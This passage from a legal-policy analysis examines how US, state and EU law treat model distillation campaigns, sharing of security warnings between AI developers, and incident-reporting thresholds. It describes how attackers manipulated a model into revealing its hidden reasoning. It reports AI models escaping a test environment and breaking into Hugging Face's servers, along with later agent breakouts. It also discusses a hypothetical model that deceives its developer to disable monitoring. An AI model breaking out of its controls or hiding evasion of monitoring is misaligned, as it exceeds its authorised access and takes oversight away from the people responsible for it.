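The number of exchanges Anthropic counted measures how hard the laboratories tried, but it is weak evidence of how much their models improved. If the average exchange contained 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, over 400 times as many. But copyists mostly use the answers in a later stage of training, where a small set of good examples can make a large difference. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes about 800,000 examples at that stage, so even 150,000 exchanges could have been useful.

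MiniMax's behaviour suggests that it valued Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In an OpenAI experiment on coding and defensive security tasks, models trained on another model's exact reasoning outperformed models trained on summaries of it, as summarised in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). This explains why people copying a model want its hidden reasoning, but it does not show how much any real laboratory has gained from it.

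Official statements differ on how much a developer gains by copying a model this way. According to a White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by Asia Times, models distilled in this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". In a joint advisory five months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development strategy. Both could be right, since a copy can be worse than the original and still save its maker a great deal of money. But the agencies were careless with some details. They wrote that DeepSeek had copied Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, although Anthropic did not release that model until late September. Their list of models that Moonshot copied includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence.

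The size of the gain from copying a model matters much less to the definition of a cybersecurity threat than it does to Congress or would in a suit for damages, because the definition does not require the harmful effort to succeed.

### The argument for calling it a threat

A developer that wants the 2015 Act's protection would argue that the copyist's queries are actions on or through an information system. It would add that the effort behind them is unauthorised, because the copyist used false identities, hid behind proxies or evaded a regional ban, and that this effort harms confidentiality, because the model's abilities are protected information.

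The first premise is easy to defend when the copier sends queries to the developer's own servers. It is weaker when a laboratory buys a collection of old conversations from a third party. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this method as harder to stop. Suppose the maker of a homework app has a million answers from Alder's model and sells them. The buyer uses a computer to download the file but never accesses Alder's system, and Alder's dispute is mainly with its own customer, the app maker.

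### Whether the effort was unauthorised

Congress did not define "unauthorized", so someone who copies a model can argue that the developer authorized the queries by accepting payment and answering them. Google's own report supports this argument because it describes model extraction as something people do with "legitimate API access".

The best guidance comes from court decisions on scraping (collecting data from websites automatically). Those decisions concern the federal hacking statute, not the 2015 Act, but a court would probably still consult them. Courts have been lenient towards people who scrape pages that anyone can read. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court thought that collecting public profiles was probably not access without authorisation, since LinkedIn required no password to view them. A model's API normally requires an account, so a developer has a better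 argument than LinkedIn had that the access was unauthorised.

The same appeals court held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that violating a website's terms of use does not by itself make access unauthorised. But it held that Power Ventures' access was unauthorised after Facebook told it in writing to stop. The company had continued, and had switched network addresses to get around a block. Another 2016 ruling, in the *Nosal* case, held that former employees whose access a company had revoked could not regain it by borrowing a current employee's password.

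These two rulings apply well to the proxy networks. If Anthropic has banned a laboratory, a reseller cannot give that laboratory permission to return. A developer that suspects a laboratory of copying its model should therefore tell the laboratory in writing to stop, and keep a record of the accounts it closes. The argument is weaker against a copyist who has used one account openly for a year without complaint from the developer.

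In *Van Buren*, its 2021 decision on the hacking statute, the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down, but did not decide whether contracts can count as gates or only technical barriers can. Developers that rely on a regional ban are therefore safer if they enforce it with software as well as stating it in their terms.

### Whether a model's abilities are confidential

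This is the weakest premise. The weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer itself sends the answers to the customer, commonly under terms that give the customer whatever rights exist in them. Alder can hardly claim that an answer is confidential from the customer who bought it.

Alder would have to argue that the secret is the ability behind the answers. It could point out that the usual definition of confidentiality includes restrictions that protect proprietary information. Alder restricts what customers may do with its answers, and a copyist who ignores the restriction gains an ability Alder meant to keep to itself.

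A plaintiff would reply that this confuses a secret with a valuable skill, since a regular diner who learns to cook in a restaurant's style has not read its recipes. The restriction in Alder's terms also limits how a customer uses an answer, while confidentiality concerns who gets to see it. The plaintiff could again quote Google's report, which states that distillation attacks do not threaten "the confidentiality, availability, or integrity of AI services", almost exactly the statute's words. Google wrote that to reassure ordinary users, not to interpret the 2015 Act, but the sentence would still be awkward for Google to explain in court.

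The Act's text and history also support the plaintiff. Congress plainly had trade-secret theft in mind, because it let the government use shared indicators to prosecute that crime, but it left the crime out of the definition of a threat. The sponsors of the failed 2012 bill had dropped intellectual-property theft from their definition, which is modest evidence for the same reading.

#### What trade-secret law adds

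Federal trade-secret law offers developers more protection, because it can protect a collection of data even when each piece is public. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a company let anyone look up life insurance quotes on its website. A competitor hired a hacker, whose program collected more than 43 million of them. The federal appeals court held that even if no single quote was secret, taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the competitor had misappropriated the database.

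A developer would compare its model's answers to the quotes in *Compulife* and the model itself to the database. The comparison is imperfect because the program in that case recovered actual entries from the database, whereas distillation produces a model that behaves similarly but has different weights.

Trade-secret law also permits reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it, which arguably includes studying a model's answers. But the statute lists misrepresentation among the improper means of obtaining a secret, so a laboratory that lied about its identity is in a worse position than one that signed up under its own name. Even if a developer proved improper means, a court would still have to decide whether misappropriating a trade secret harms "confidentiality" under the 2015 Act. It probably often does, since the owner has lost control of information it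 took steps to protect.

#### Hidden reasoning

A developer has a much better case that copying is a cybersecurity threat when the copyist extracts information that the developer withholds from every customer. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide it or show only a summary. That reasoning is information on the developer's system, and the developer restricts who can see it.

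OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign to extract such reasoning that began in early July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it reproduced the reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database. According to O'Shei, one of the defences OpenAI has since adopted is that when a user edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it, so the user can no longer ask the model to unpack that reasoning under a new pretext.

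The definition does not require a break-in, so it should not matter if a plaintiff objects that nobody broke into anything. An employee who tricks a colleague into reading out a confidential file has harmed its confidentiality, just as a burglar would.

This distinction means that the largest campaign Anthropic described may be the hardest to bring within the Act. MiniMax's campaign accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges, and Anthropic's description suggests that it mostly collected ordinary answers about code. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces a new explanation and doesn't necessarily reveal the original reasoning. Moonshot's later attempt to reconstruct Claude's reasoning is the clearest threat of the three.

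### When a broken term of service is the only wrong

Even if all three premises hold, the Act excludes conduct that "solely" violates consumer terms. This exclusion is relevant because Google says unauthorised distillation violates its terms of service, and Anthropic described the three campaigns against it as violations of its terms and regional restrictions.

#### Consumer and business terms

Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms both forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing model. On a plain reading, the exclusion for violations of consumer terms does not cover a laboratory that breaks the commercial terms.

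Copyists use subscriptions as well as the API. NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. If those subscriptions came with consumer terms, the copyist could argue that the exclusion applies because the word "consumer" describes the contract, not the user. The model's developer would answer that a company with 200 engineers is not a consumer, whatever terms it accepted. The copyist's reading is closer to the text, but it would let a commercial copyist improve its legal position by buying the cheaper product, which a court might be reluctant to accept.

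#### Fraud and stolen credentials

The word "solely" matters when a copyist has done something wrong besides breaching the developer's terms of service. A useful test is whether the conduct would still be unlawful if the developer had no terms of service.

Using stolen passwords or payment cards clearly passes that test, so the exclusion doesn't apply. Lying to obtain something of value probably passes too. Anthropic said that copyists most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up programmes. A laboratory that pretends to be a university to get cheaper access may have committed fraud against the developer, whether or not the two had a contract.

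The use of a false name is less clear. Many people use one online for harmless reasons, and a customer who pays the full price under an invented name may have broken only the terms. If the false name was the only way to get past a ban on the customer's country or company, the developer can argue that the customer obtained access by deception. The Department of Homeland Security and the Justice Department, which read the exclusion narrowly, would probably agree if the conduct otherwise met the definition of a threat. A court that read the exclusion more broadly would ask whether anything other than the terms made the conduct unauthorised. Evidence that the customer evaded a technical block or ignored a written order to stop would help the developer show this.

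Proving fraud means the exclusion does not apply, but it does not prove harm to confidentiality. For example, a laboratory could buy access with a stolen card and then collect only ordinary answers. The theft of the card or password could be a threat, since it affects the victim's account, and the developer could share the details needed to stop it. Sharing a warning about the copying would still depend on the argument about confidentiality.

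The following results are probable readings of the text, and no court has confirmed any of them.

| Campaign | Probable result |
|---|---|
| A customer uses a consumer account in their own name and trains a model on the answers | Not a threat |
| A company does the same through a business account | The exclusion does not apply, but harm to confidentiality is doubtful |
| A banned laboratory returns under false names and collects ordinary answers | Uncertain |
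| A laboratory uses stolen accounts to collect ordinary answers | The account theft is a threat, but the copying is uncertain |
| A laboratory tricks a model into revealing hidden reasoning | Probably a threat |

### What a developer can share

As with jailbreaks, a developer can instead describe how the copyist defeated a security control. Software that hides a model's reasoning protects the confidentiality of information, so it should count as a security control. A check on customers' identities might count if the developer uses it to keep out people who attack its systems, but that is harder to argue if its only purpose is to keep out competitors.

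This route protects less. It covers the method and may not cover the names of the people who used it, and the antitrust exemption requires that the sharing help with a threat. Applied to the four kinds of information that the Center for a New American Security has proposed sharing, the difference looks like this:

| Information | If the campaign is a threat | If there is only a method of defeating a control |
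|---|---|---|
| Account indicators, such as a payment method that many accounts share | Protected if needed to recognise the accounts | Usually hard to justify |
| Network origins, such as the addresses of a proxy service | Protected | Protected only if they help explain the method |
| Patterns of behaviour, such as hundreds of accounts sending requests in turn | Protected | Protected if the pattern is part of the method |
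| Hashed prompts | Protected if the prompts are part of the campaign | Protected if the prompt is the trick itself |

Patterns of behaviour are probably the safest and most useful of these, because they describe what to look for without identifying any customer. A warning could describe accounts that reach their maximum usage on the first day and ask about one narrow subject. The three agencies recommend looking for similar signs, including heavier use than the customer's subscription would suggest.

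Hashed prompts are of limited use, because an ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the text changes, and the copyists who targeted Anthropic sent variations of the same prompt. Two companies could instead use a technique that gives similar texts similar fingerprints, but these fingerprints reveal more about the original text. Someone can also identify a short or predictable prompt from its hash by guessing texts until one matches. If the copyist uses a fixed template, Alder could send Birch the template, with any customer's data removed.

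Account indicators need the most care. One proxy network mixed copying with other people's requests, so some of the accounts may have carried traffic for a student or a small business that wanted cheap access. Alder should remove unrelated personal information and say how confident it is about each account, so that Birch does not treat a suspicion as proof.

Alder's motive also matters, because protecting hidden reasoning from extraction is a cybersecurity purpose and protecting its lead over a competitor is not. Alder will find it easier to defend a warning that explains which information is at risk and how the recipient can protect it than a complaint about a rival's cheap model.

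### When an account list becomes a customer list

The Act does not permit companies to exchange customer lists, and every account belongs to a customer of some kind. If every list of accounts counted as a customer list, companies could not share account indicators. Congress can't have intended that, so a court should look at how the company chose the names on the list.

If Alder lists 24,000 accounts because each showed signs of coordinated copying, it has made a list of suspects, despite the length. A list of its 50 largest buyers in Singapore would be a customer list, even if Alder suspects that copyists operate there. Including what each account spends would make the problem worse, because Birch could see which customers are worth pursuing.

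Resellers are a difficult case because a copyist may work through a legitimate company that resells access to many models and is also one of Alder's biggest customers. Birch might need the reseller's name to find the copyist's traffic, but it does not need to know how much business the reseller does with Alder or on what terms.

Two companies can also compare lists without exchanging them. In a method called private set intersection, each company encrypts its list of suspicious accounts, and the calculation reveals only the entries that both lists contain. Neither company learns about the other's ordinary customers if each includes only accounts it has separately flagged. Running the same calculation on their full customer databases would reveal which customers they have in common, which is the kind of information the ban exists to protect.

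### When blocking becomes a boycott

An agreement to cut off a copyist carries more antitrust risk than one to cut off an ordinary hacker, because the copyist usually sells a competing model. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court said that the boycotts it had condemned outright often denied a competitor something it needed to compete, and that the companies behind them often had a dominant position. An agreement by Alder, Birch and a third leading developer to refuse to serve a cheaper rival would closely fit that description.

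The developers would have a reasonable defence. A competitor has no general right to buy a model's answers and train on them, and each developer may refuse on its own. But a plaintiff will then ask why they needed an agreement. Deciding separately is again safer, and Birch's decision is easier to defend if its terms banned the conduct before Alder's warning arrived.

The three agencies also recommend subtly altering answers when a developer suspects copying, to make them less useful for training. Google says it already has defences that can degrade the performance of a copied model. A developer can do this alone to protect its own system, but if several agreed to give certain customers worse answers, they would be agreeing on the quality of what they sell, and some of those customers may be innocent.

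Altered answers could also fall outside the definition of a defensive measure, which excludes anything that substantially harms someone else's system or information. A less detailed answer probably wouldn't cause such harm, but one designed to plant a hidden flaw in the copyist's next model might, and the flaw could also affect that model's users.

### Distillation as ordinary competition

Some people object to calling distillation theft. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) called Google's view that model extraction is intellectual property theft "a somewhat loaded position". American developers face lawsuits from writers, artists and media organisations alleging that the companies trained models on their work without permission or payment. A developer that defends training on other people's books needs to explain why it objects to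 others training on its models' answers. The lawsuits are mostly about copyright, while disputes over distillation are mostly about contracts and access, but the moral complaint is similar.

An article from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the campaign against distillation as a new round of technology controls, and says it reveals American unease about China's progress, especially its open-source models. This explains part of the motive, because American officials say openly that they want to preserve a lead, but it does not address the evidence of false accounts.

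American law has also long allowed people to copy products that no patent or copyright protects. In *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft Boats* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that banned boat builders from using a competitor's hull as a mould. Moulding was quick and cheap, and it took advantage of someone else's design work, much as distillation does. The Court held that the state could not give the designer protection that federal patent law withheld. But a boat builder can buy a competitor's boat openly, and the decision does not excuse lying to the seller or breaking a contract.

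Defences against copying also disadvantage honest customers. O'Shei objects that users pay for a model's reasoning and need to see it, because it often shows the first sign that an automated task is going wrong. If a developer calls every attempt to see that reasoning an attack, some of its warnings will be about customers who were only checking the model's work.

These objections are strongest against treating all distillation as a threat, and much weaker against a warning about stolen credentials or a trick for extracting hidden reasoning.

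### What the government has said and proposed

In a memorandum on distillation issued on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy promised to promote wider information sharing by American developers and to help them detect unauthorised extraction, as Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reported. The government also promised to share its own intelligence with the companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Like the White House memorandum of December, these pledges cannot create an antitrust exemption.

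In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further and issued a cybersecurity advisory urging companies to compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. The advisory described those copying models as gaining "unauthorized access". A developer could cite that wording as evidence that security agencies regard distillation as a security matter. But the agencies did not say that distillation meets the 2015 Act's definition of a threat, and such a statement would not bind a court.

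On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would create a public list of those responsible for model extraction and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. If sanctions prohibited American companies from dealing with a listed laboratory, each developer would have to refuse it, and developers would not need a risky agreement among themselves to do so.

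The AI Cyber Defense Act is an October 2026 House bill from Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that supports open models.

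A federal definition would give lawyers something to cite, but it would not change the wording of the 2015 Act. It would reflect the bill's focus on four countries, while the Act applies to threats from anywhere. Google has seen extraction attempts by companies around the world, and a warning about a Texas company copying a model would raise the same legal problems as one about a company in Beijing.

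## Incident thresholds that trigger a duty to report in the United States

The 2015 Act allows companies to share warnings but doesn't require them to report anything. Other American laws do require reports, but only above a much higher threshold. If somebody tries stolen passwords on Alder's login page and every attempt fails, Alder can warn Birch because the attempts "may result in" harm to its systems, but none of the reporting laws below would require Alder to tell anyone.

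Legislators deliberately make the duty to report narrower than the permission to share, and they tend to limit it to events that have already done serious harm. A company can ignore a permission, but a duty takes staff away from repairs during the worst hours of an attack and exposes the company to a penalty if it misjudges the threshold. A low threshold would also flood officials with reports of failed logins and routine scans. California has set its threshold so high that a developer could have the weights of its best model stolen without having to report it.

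### The federal reporting act of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require companies in sectors such as energy and banking to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The general federal definition of an incident includes events that put a system in imminent but not actual jeopardy. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 excludes these events, so a "cyber incident" under the Act must actually jeopardise a system or the information on it. If a developer learns that attackers plan to knock its service offline and blocks them in time, it has no cyber incident to report under the Act.

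The incident must also be "substantial". Congress left the exact criteria to CISA but set a minimum in the U.S. Code. An incident can qualify by causing a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a serious impact on the safety of operational systems. It can also qualify by disrupting business or industrial operations, as ransomware often does. Unauthorised access can be enough if the attacker came in through a compromised cloud provider, other data host or supplier.

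A substantial incident is a "covered cyber incident" when it happens to a "covered entity", a company subject to the rule. The company must report the incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. If the company pays a ransom, it must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was not otherwise serious enough to require a report. It must also preserve relevant data and send updates until it has resolved the incident. If a company fails to report, CISA can request the information directly and then issue a subpoena, which the Justice Department can enforce in court.

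Only the organisation that suffers an incident has to report it. If the duty had been in force and had applied to both companies when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face would have had to report the intrusion into its servers, and OpenAI would have had to report only what the models did to its own systems. Congress excluded incidents caused in good faith at the system owner's specific request, such as during a security test. That exclusion would probably not have helped OpenAI, which had asked its models to attack a test target and not the rest of its research infrastructure.

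### Whether the federal rule will apply to AI developers

No private company has to comply with CIRCIA yet, because its duties start on dates that CISA will set in a final rule. CISA published its proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements*, in April 2024 and missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target, which CISA also missed. It sent a draft to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the draft was still pending on 10 November and that only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

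A covered entity must belong to a critical infrastructure sector. JD Supra's *Entities Subject to Reporting Requirements* lists these sectors, which include information technology but not AI as a separate sector. Within them, the 2024 proposal would cover every company above the government's small-business size limit for its industry. It would also cover smaller companies that meet sector-specific criteria, which in information technology include supplying technology to the federal government and selling certain security-critical software. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate of 316,244 affected organisations.

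Under that wording, the largest AI developers would almost certainly be covered, because they sell software services, far exceed any small-business limit, and often supply federal agencies. A start-up that releases open models and has no government customers might fall outside the rule.

The final rule may be narrower. Mascellino notes that many commenters asked CISA to reduce its scope, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, looked for hints of changes in the agency's June meetings. But the draft is not public, and the law firm Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how much CISA has changed the rule. If the agency keeps the criterion for federal suppliers, most leading developers will probably still have to report.

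### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, applies to AI models rather than to computer networks in general. It requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

California's statute requires any "frontier developer" to report incidents, regardless of revenue. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) instead describes the duty as applying to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. The state encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold but does not require it, even if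 those models have the same abilities as models above it.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or copying of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm resulting from it |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the conduct must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

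#### Stolen weights

Under California's SB 53, theft of model weights is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The online summary *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* omits this condition when it lists unauthorised transfer of the weights. The grammar suggests that the condition applies to access and modification as well as copying, because all three share one object, "the model weights", and the condition comes after it. A regulator who wanted earlier reports might still argue that it applies only to copying, so that a break-in alone would be reportable.

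A slight injury to one person is enough, but the developer has to connect it to the theft. If thieves copy Alder's weights in January and use the model in June to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies, the theft has resulted in a death. Alder's 15 days probably start when it discovers that connection, not when it discovered the theft. It may never discover the connection, since the hospital may have no way of knowing whose model the attackers used.

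The deadline shortens to 24 hours when a developer learns that "a critical safety incident" could soon kill or badly hurt someone. This applies only if the event already meets the definition of a critical safety incident. If Alder learns that the thieves are about to attack the hospital, the definitions do not require it to tell anyone until somebody gets hurt. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, and the legislature can hardly have wanted it to wait.

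Alder could also ask whether the theft counts as a catastrophic risk that has materialised. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. Property includes intangible property, and the weights of a leading model might be worth that much. But the model itself must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control. A theft in which a person copies files with a stolen password does not meet this condition.

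A model that copied its own weights to an outside server might meet the $1 billion threshold if the loss was large enough. A fall in the developer's share price would not count toward that total because, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lost equity value is not property loss.

#### Loss of control

SB 53 does not define loss of control. The incident in which models left OpenAI's test environment and entered Hugging Face's servers seems to fit any ordinary meaning of the term. But no death or injury is known to have followed, so OpenAI had nothing to report to California on that ground.

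The deception provision is the only one that does not require harm, but it fits the episode poorly. It applies only if the models used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI, and exploiting a software flaw to escape a test environment is not obviously deceptive. The provision also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not have applied if the models had also misled OpenAI.

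Oddly, under these thresholds a developer could have to report a model that switches off a monitoring system and hides this from the developer, even if nobody is harmed. The developer would not have to report a model that openly breaks into another company unless somebody is hurt or the damage is enormous.

A small state office cannot investigate every security failure at every developer, which is a reason to set a high threshold. But the legislature found that timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Stolen weights are an emerging risk from the day of the theft, and by the time someone has been injured through their use, the authorities have lost their best chance to prevent it.

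### New York's amended RAISE Act

New York's legislature originally chose a lower threshold. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 counted theft of model weights as a safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, provided that the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A model acting on its own without a user's request also counted, under the same condition. Alder would probably have had to report the theft of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

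Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and the 2026 amendments replaced much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53. The definition of a critical safety incident now closely follows California's, so stolen weights and loss of control generally count only if they cause death or bodily injury. New York kept a 72-hour deadline, shorter than California's, and developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

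Because New York's definition now matches California's, developers do not have to apply two definitions to the same event. However, New York's original text would have provided earlier warning.

### Material incidents at public companies

Publicly traded companies have a separate duty to investors. Under a rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, they must decide without unreasonable delay whether a cybersecurity incident is material and, if it is, disclose it in a public filing within four business days of that decision. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, even if nobody is hurt. The theft of a company's main model would very likely be material if the company sells little else, but the decision would be harder for a conglomerate with large profits from advertising.

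### What protection a report earns

Because a company that reports an attack gives the government a written account of its own failures, Congress attached several protections to reports made under the 2022 Act. These protections are in section 681e of the U.S. Code.

Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over the submission of a required report. Neither courts nor regulators can use as evidence the report or any drafts and messages that the company created solely to prepare it, but the original server logs and emails remain available to a plaintiff. The report is exempt from freedom of information laws, and submitting it does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.

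Regulators cannot use information that they obtained solely through a report to CISA to penalise or otherwise regulate the company. This protection does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting duty by reporting to CISA. Companies then avoid filing a second report, but that regulator can use the information to regulate them.

The bar on lawsuits applies only to litigation "solely based on the submission" of a report to CISA. If Alder's customers sue because poor security exposed their data, Alder cannot end the case by pointing out that it reported the breach. The report must also comply with the final rule, so it seems no company can rely on the bar yet. Until then, a company that reports voluntarily can seek protection from disclosure under CISA's programme for critical infrastructure information, as Mascellino notes, or send threat indicators under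 the 2015 Act.

California's SB 53 offers less protection. It exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law, but it has no comparable bar on lawsuits and does not stop the state's attorney general from using a report against the developer. If Alder wanted to tell California about a theft that it had no duty to report, it might do better to send threat indicators under the 2015 Act, because a state cannot use those to regulate a company's lawful activity. Securities filings are public, and investors can sue over what they contain.

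#### Telling a competitor the same thing

None of these protections applies when a company gives a competitor the same information. If Alder sends its CISA report to Birch, a suit over that disclosure does not arise solely from the submission to CISA. The 2022 Act also contains no antitrust exemption, so Alder would have to rely on the 2015 Act.

Alder should also write a separate warning for Birch instead of sending it the CISA report. A report to CISA must describe the security defences that were in place and the effect on the company's operations, where that information is available. Birch needs to know which flaw the intruders exploited and how to recognise them, but not how Alder defends the rest of its network or how long its service was down. Sending the report could also weaken its protection from being used as evidence, because a plaintiff could argue that Birch's copy, and the emails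 about it, did not exist solely for reporting to the government.

Birch may eventually hear about the attack from CISA, which must immediately check whether a reported incident is part of a continuing threat and, where it can, quickly send anonymous threat indicators to those who need them. But Alder could have waited up to 72 hours before reporting, and Birch would not learn whose weights the intruders had taken.

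### Stolen weights under each law

Suppose that on a Monday in December 2026, Alder confirms that intruders used an employee's password to copy the weights of its best model, which it trained with more than 10^26 operations. The intruders have not asked for a ransom, and nobody has been hurt.

| Law | Must Alder report? | Recipient and deadline | Does it protect a warning to Birch? |
|---|---|---|---|
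| 2022 Act | Not yet. Probably yes once the final rule applies, if Alder is a covered entity | CISA, 72 hours after Alder reasonably believes a covered incident has occurred | No |
| SB 53 | No, unless death or bodily injury follows | Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after discovering the critical safety incident | No |
| Amended RAISE Act | No. From 1 January 2027, probably only if death or bodily injury follows | New office in the Department of Financial Services, 72 hours | No |
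| Securities rule | Only if Alder is a public company and the theft is material | Public filing, four business days after deciding it is material | No |
| 2015 Act | No | None | Yes, for indicators and defensive measures, while the Act is in force |

The 2022 Act would be the most demanding for a private company, because the theft of its most valuable files is clearly a "substantial loss of confidentiality". But if Alder is privately held, none of these laws requires it to report the theft in December 2026. It may still have duties under its contracts, especially those with government customers.

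None of the reporting laws forbids Alder from warning Birch, but only the 2015 Act protects Alder if it does. If the Act lapses on 11 December and Alder discovers the theft the following Monday, Alder will have no duty to tell the government and no statutory protection for warning Birch.

The same laws require even less reporting of the other attacks on models. Copying a model through its public interface does not involve access to the weights, so even the largest distillation campaign would not meet California's definition on that ground. Under the 2022 Act, a developer might have to report large-scale extraction of hidden reasoning if CISA considered it a substantial loss of confidentiality. A jailbreak that produces forbidden text would not normally qualify.

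### The AI task force and voluntary reports

Because so few reporting duties are in force, the federal government depends largely on companies to report incidents voluntarily. On 12 November 2026, a White House task force on AI discussed ways for critical infrastructure companies to share details of attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences, according to an administration spokesperson cited in Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

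The task force's vice chair, Emil Michael, who leads on technology at the Defense Department, also described progress on national standards for AI developers on reporting safety incidents and sharing cybersecurity information. Reuters gave no details of the standards, and EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026) stresses that the members discussed possible approaches and did not adopt a rule or a new legal protection. One of the task force's three subcommittees works on incident reporting and response.

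Recent experience supports a standard for developers. Reuters reports that after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI and other companies disclosed further cases in which AI agents had broken out of their controls, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found out. Fear of lawsuits may explain part of the delay, but better legal protection would not lead a developer to disclose a breakout that it had failed to notice or preferred to keep quiet. A duty to report would address deliberate silence, provided it applied before anyone was injured.

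The government would also have to decide who receives the reports. CISA has the statutory role under the 2022 Act and has just expanded its voluntary reporting form to collect more detail about how an attack happened. Yet Geller (2026) wrote in October, in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the government's latest AI security project. If the White House task force creates a separate channel for AI developers, Alder could have to report one theft to two federal bodies, and Section 681e would protect only the report to CISA.

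## How European and British law treat sharing between competitors

Congress cannot exempt anyone from European law, so a developer that warns a rival in Paris must also comply with European competition law. The European Union encourages companies to share security information, but none of its main cybersecurity laws exempts this sharing from competition law, as the 2015 Act exempts it from American antitrust law. Britain has no such exemption for security warnings either.

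### What the NIS2 Directive encourages

*Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, is the European Union's main cybersecurity law. It mostly applies to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and cloud computing. Member states had to write it into their own law by October 2024. Ireland, where several American AI developers have their European headquarters, approved its bill for publication only in 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *National Cyber Security Bill 2026 published* (2026).

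Under Article 29, member states must ensure that companies can exchange security information voluntarily. This can include threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attackers' tactics, details of particular attackers and indicators of compromise, which are traces that help defenders recognise an attack. The exchange must aim to prevent, detect or respond to incidents, or limit their effects, and it must improve security.

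The directive does not list AI development among its sectors. A developer that sells access through an API might count as a cloud provider, though the definition refers to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources", which fits rented servers better than a chatbot. Member states must let companies outside the directive's scope take part "where relevant", so a developer could probably join a sharing arrangement either way.

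Companies covered by the rules must tell the authorities when they join an information-sharing arrangement, even a fairly informal one. According to *Frequently asked questions* (2026) from Fimea, the Finnish medicines regulator, joining the national cybersecurity centre's mailing list for security bulletins is enough to require notification.

NIS2 uses four terms for events of different severity:

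| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber threat | Something that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm information systems, their users and other people | Criminals advertise a tool for hijacking AI agents |
| Near miss | An event that could have compromised data or services but did not | A developer blocks an attempt to copy its weights |
| Incident | An event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services | An intruder reads a few customers' prompts |
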